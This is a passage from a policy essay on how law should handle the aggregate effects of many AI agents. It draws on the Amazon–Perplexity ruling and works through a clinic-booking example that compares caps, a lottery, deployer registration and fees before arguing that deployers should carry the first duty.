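The appeals judges examined how the assistant works, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser on the shopper's own computer fetches Amazon's page. The assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The law punishes someone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without permission, and the judges held that the shopper was the one accessing Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. They stressed that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left other claims open, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

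The court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21. It had just begun to block Muse, Meta's assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that unauthorized agents violate conditions that Amazon's customers have agreed to (Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

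The ruling leaves the shopper as the obvious person to sue. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Amazon seems unlikely to sue its own customers, and a law that holds each shopper responsible would do little about thousands of agents acting at once.

Under the ruling, whom the law targets also depends on how an agent connects to a site. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), companies that run agents should avoid connecting to other people's sites directly from their own servers. An agent puts the same load on the shop whichever computer makes the connection, so a rule about aggregate harm should not depend on that.

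A victory for Amazon would also have hurt reporters and researchers, who use software to collect information from websites. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, and the American Civil Liberties Union told the court that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalism and research in the public interest (Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026)).

### Ticket bots, restaurant tables and paid visits

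Goldman compares the Perplexity ruling with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers grab seats. The facts are murky, but as he reads them, the brokers ran the software and RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses. So a court may still hold responsible a supplier that does enough for its users, though it's unclear how much that is.

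In 2016 Congress made it illegal to get around the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, and to resell tickets obtained that way. A New York State law that took effect in 2025 forbids services from selling restaurant reservations without the restaurant's written agreement. Both laws were written with resellers in mind, including brokers who use bots to pose as thousands of ticket buyers. The New York law doesn't stop an assistant from booking a table at every restaurant in town for its own user, because the assistant sells nothing. Similarly, if ten thousand real fans had agents that each bought two tickets in the first second, they would be within the purchase limit and leave nothing for people who click by hand.

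Other sites have started to charge AI crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages, often to train AI models. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, began testing a system that lets a site demand payment for each page a crawler fetches. This can work for crawlers that identify themselves, but a personal agent working through its user's browser can look like any other visitor.

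### Whom to bind

A rule for AI agents could bind the user, the site the agent visits, the developer or the deployer. The *deployer* puts the agent to work, and is usually a company that offers agents to the public or uses them in its own business. The *developer* made the underlying model. One company can be both, and a person who runs an agent on a home computer is both user and deployer.

Leonia and Tyrol put their rules on drivers, which sets a precedent for binding users. But a driver can read the sign and see the street, while someone who has told an assistant to find a clinic appointment may not know how often it checks, let alone how many other assistants are doing the same.

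Like a town that controls its own streets, a website can limit agents' visits or require a login without asking anyone, and it has good reason to. But it protects only itself, so no website has a reason to stop thousands of agents from sending their users down the same village street. A site may also have commercial reasons to refuse agents. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that agents bypass the personalization built into its pages.

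RealPage is the best precedent for binding developers, because one supplier's software influenced the rents of many landlords. But RealPage ran that software itself and received the landlords' data, while a company that publishes its model for anyone to download may never learn who uses it. The agents' instructions also matter a great deal, as Mori and Johnson found, and the deployer usually writes them.

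The Airbnb and Waymo cases support a rule that binds deployers. Both companies have records of everything that happens on their systems and can change it centrally. But Waymo can clear an area of all its cars, while the agents on a clinic's booking page may come from dozens of deployers that know nothing about one another.

### Identifying the agents

California's notices to driverless car companies work because every car has a license plate. Agents could carry a similar identifier. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, a deployer publishes a cryptographic key and its agents sign each request with the matching secret key, so the site can check who sent it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists standards for agent identity among the gaps that still need filling.

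An unsigned agent in an ordinary browser may not stand out the way a car without a plate does. Signing can also work against the deployer. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, but could block it more easily if it did. Deployers will probably sign only if they get something in return or the law requires it. A clinic, for example, could give signed agents a direct list of open appointments and apply strict limits to everyone else.

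The signature should name the deployer, not the patient. A register of who seeks which doctor would be far more sensitive than the host data that Engelmayer stopped New York from collecting. The deployer could give each user a number that means nothing to outsiders. The clinic could then report that user 4417 is causing trouble, and only the deployer would know who that is.

### Ten thousand agents and one clinic

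Suppose patients at a clinic cancel 50 appointments a day, and each freed appointment goes to whoever sees it first. Twelve thousand people want one. Ten thousand of them have an agent that checks the booking page every minute, which makes 14.4 million requests a day, or 167 a second. The other 2,000 check it themselves three times a day.

If the checks come evenly through the day, each is equally likely to be the first to find a free appointment. The 2,000 people without agents make 6,000 of the 14.4 million checks, so together they get one appointment every 48 days on average. If appointments were shared in proportion to the number of people in each group, they would get about eight a day.

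The people with agents gain nothing as a group from checking so often. If all their agents checked once an hour, each would still have a chance of about 0.5% a day. But if one went back to checking every minute, its chance would rise to about 25%, so every user has a strong reason to want a faster agent.

The clinic knows its patients, so it can cap each one at 24 checks a day, whether a person or an agent makes them. Like arXiv, it doesn't need to detect AI. Automated requests fall to 240,000. The people without agents together get a little over one appointment a day, because they still check only an eighth as often as the agents. A cap of three would remove that disadvantage, but anyone who checked three times in the morning would be locked out for the rest of the day. The cap also has the same loophole as arXiv's rule, since a patient with four willing relatives can use their accounts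 too.

In a **lottery**, each patient enters once a day, and the clinic draws 50 names. Checking more often no longer helps, so the agents send only 10,000 entries, and the people without agents get their eight appointments. This hurts patients with urgent needs, unless the clinic gives them priority, and those who could have used an appointment cancelled an hour beforehand. Agents could also enter their users at every clinic in the city, so a patient who won three appointments would hold two that others need.

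*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) explains why the draw works better than checking each request. It considers buildings where agents for different tenants might compete for limited heat or electricity. If a control system approves requests one at a time, each approval leaves less for the next, so agents race to ask first. The system therefore needs a rule for dividing the supply. The clinic's lottery is such a rule, while the cap only slows the race.

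**Registration of deployers.** The clinic could accept automated requests only from registered companies, much as New York allows bookings only for registered homes. Suppose ten companies run all the agents and the clinic lets each make one check a minute for all its users combined. Automated requests would fall to 14,400 a day, a thousandth of the original number. People without agents would make 6,000 of about 20,000 checks and get around 15 appointments a day, nearly twice their proportional share.

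The limit on each company is essential because any one of the ten could take more than four-fifths of the appointments by checking every second. Each company would also decide which of its users get the appointments it finds, and might favor those who pay for a better plan. People who run their own agents would be shut out, and so would small companies that can't afford to register with every clinic.

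**A fee.** At a tenth of a cent per request, an agent that checks every minute costs $1.44 a day, or about $30 over three weeks. To see how much that reduces the checking, suppose getting an appointment sooner is worth *V* dollars to each user. If there are *R* checks a day in total, each check finds one of the 50 appointments with a chance of 50/*R* and is worth 50*V*/*R*. Users keep adding checks until the next one is worth no more than it costs:

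50*V*/*R* = 0.001, so *R* = 50,000*V*

If *V* is $20, there are a million checks a day, about 7% of the original number. If *V* is $288, there are 14.4 million, the same as without the fee. Either way, users together pay 50*V* a day, the full value of the appointments to them, so the fee works like an auction. The clinic at least gets the money, but in practice *V* depends on what people can afford, so poorer patients lose. When *V* is $20, people without agents together get only about one appointment every three days, even if the clinic lets them check for free. Free checks would also give users a reason to have their agents pass as people.

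| Measure | Automated requests a day | Appointments a day for the 2,000 people without agents | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 million | 0.02 | People without agents |
| Cap of 24 checks each | 240,000 | 1.2 | People without agents, but less |
| Lottery | 10,000 | 8.3 | Urgent cases; patients who could have come at short notice |
| Ten registered deployers, one check a minute each | 14,400 | 15 | People who run their own agents; small deployers |
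| Fee of a tenth of a cent, *V* = $20 | 1 million | 0.3 | Poorer patients; people without agents |

The lottery is the best of these for the clinic because it ends the reward for speed and does not depend on telling agents from people. New York's charges on taxi trips are weak support for the fee. A city can charge for road space because drivers can choose another time or route, but most people think medical appointments should go to those who need them.

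### Testing agents in groups

A deployer could look for such effects before a new agent reaches millions of people. A company that runs shopping or booking agents could follow the example of Google's routing trial by switching a new version on and off by the day and comparing the load on the sites its agents visit.

Google could see much of the effect in its own records, because so many drivers use its app. A deployer with 5% of the agents on a booking page can't see the rest. Testing only its own agents wouldn't be enough either, given Lee's results with mixed models. With 20 deployers there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, far more than any one deployer would test. If a regulator could require deployers to lend it their agents, it could test the most common mixtures. But Reid and colleagues say that methods for testing several agents together are still missing, so a law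 that required such tests now would demand something nobody yet knows how to do well.

### The argument for starting with deployers

The clinic can solve its problem alone because it decides how to give out its own appointments. Often nobody is in that position. When thousands of agents send their users down one street or push up rents in a neighborhood, a rule has to bind somebody who controls the agents. The argument for starting with the deployer is as follows.

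1. Aggregate harm comes from many agents doing the same thing, so a user with one agent can neither see it nor prevent it.
2. The first duty should go to a party that can see what a large group of agents is doing and can change it at a reasonable cost.
3. Deployers can do this, because they have the records and set the instructions, the timing and the limits.
4. Developers and the sites visited are usually in a worse position. A developer often can't see what deployers do with its model, and a site sees only its own visitors and has little reason to protect anyone else.
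5. Deployers can charge their users for the cost of compliance, so most of it reaches the people the agents work for.

Deployers should therefore have the first duty to identify their agents, limit their combined demand and answer complaints. Other parties should have duties where the deployer can't act or where they caused the problem themselves.

The third premise is true of a company with a million users but much less true of one with fifty. The fourth needs an exception, because the road game showed that the model matters as well as the instructions. A deployer would have trouble discovering how a model behaves in groups, so developers should at least have to share the results of their own group tests with deployers.

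### Objections to the argument

Anyone can download a capable model and free software that runs it as an agent, and then no company stands between the user and the clinic. The person who runs the agent is the deployer. A single agent hardly matters, but ten thousand people running the same free program, which checks once a minute by default, are a problem. A law could make whoever distributes the program responsible for sensible default settings, but an anonymous volunteer abroad is hard to punish. Unlike most short-term rental hosts, people who run their own agents don't need a platform, so the argument for placing the rule on deployers fails here. Measures such as the lottery still work, because they apply to any agent, whoever runs it.

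Harm may also come from so many deployers that no single one makes a difference. Suppose the clinic's server can handle 100 requests a second, and the 167 it receives come from a thousand deployers with ten agents each. If one deployer stopped, the site would be just as slow, and about 400 would have to stop at once to bring it back to normal. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant, and each deployer can truthfully say that it would have. Navigation companies can make a similar argument about France's ban on "mass use" of secondary roads.

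A limit on conduct avoids the problem. If the law allows an agent one check an hour, a deployer whose agent checks every minute breaks it whatever other deployers do, just as police can ticket a speeding driver without showing that this car made the street dangerous. Another possibility is collective liability. In 1980 California's highest court let people harmed by a drug recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market share, because the victims couldn't find out which company had made the pills that harmed them. But each company's pills had probably harmed somebody, while ten agents on their own harm nobody. The sums could also be too small to collect. If the overload cost the clinic $5,000, each deployer would owe $5, which is less than it would cost to send the bill. Collective liability makes more sense where a few large deployers account for most of the traffic.

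Deployers could also move to a place with looser rules. New York's ban seems to have pushed some short-term rentals into New Jersey, and an agent company can move more easily than an apartment. But its users and the clinic stay where they are, so the law can apply to anyone whose agents serve local residents or visit local sites, wherever the company is based. Sites can refuse agents that don't carry a registered signature, but only if they can recognize them as agents, and a foreign company whose agents use the customer's own browser would be hard to catch. Agents are more likely to shift between sites than companies are to relocate. If one clinic sets strict limits, agents will spend more time on the next clinic's page, as cars would on the next town's street, so neighboring clinics need a common rule.

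The last objection is that duties like these favor large companies. If a group test costs $100,000, a deployer with a million agents pays 10 cents for each and one with 500 agents pays $200. But if small companies were fully exempt, all ten thousand agents at the clinic could come from 20 companies with 500 agents each. A better rule would spare small deployers the tests and detailed reports but apply the request limit and the signature requirement to everyone, since these cost little. A single public registry would also save small deployers from registering separately with thousands of sites.

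Sites can hurt small deployers more than regulators do. Amazon can block an assistant overnight, and a company much smaller than Meta has little to bargain with. A law could require sites to admit registered agents that stay within the limits. Amazon would surely object, since it compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and argues that a business should decide whether to take part. That argument is fairly strong for a private shop but much weaker for a public clinic, which has to serve its patients however they contact it, including through an agent.
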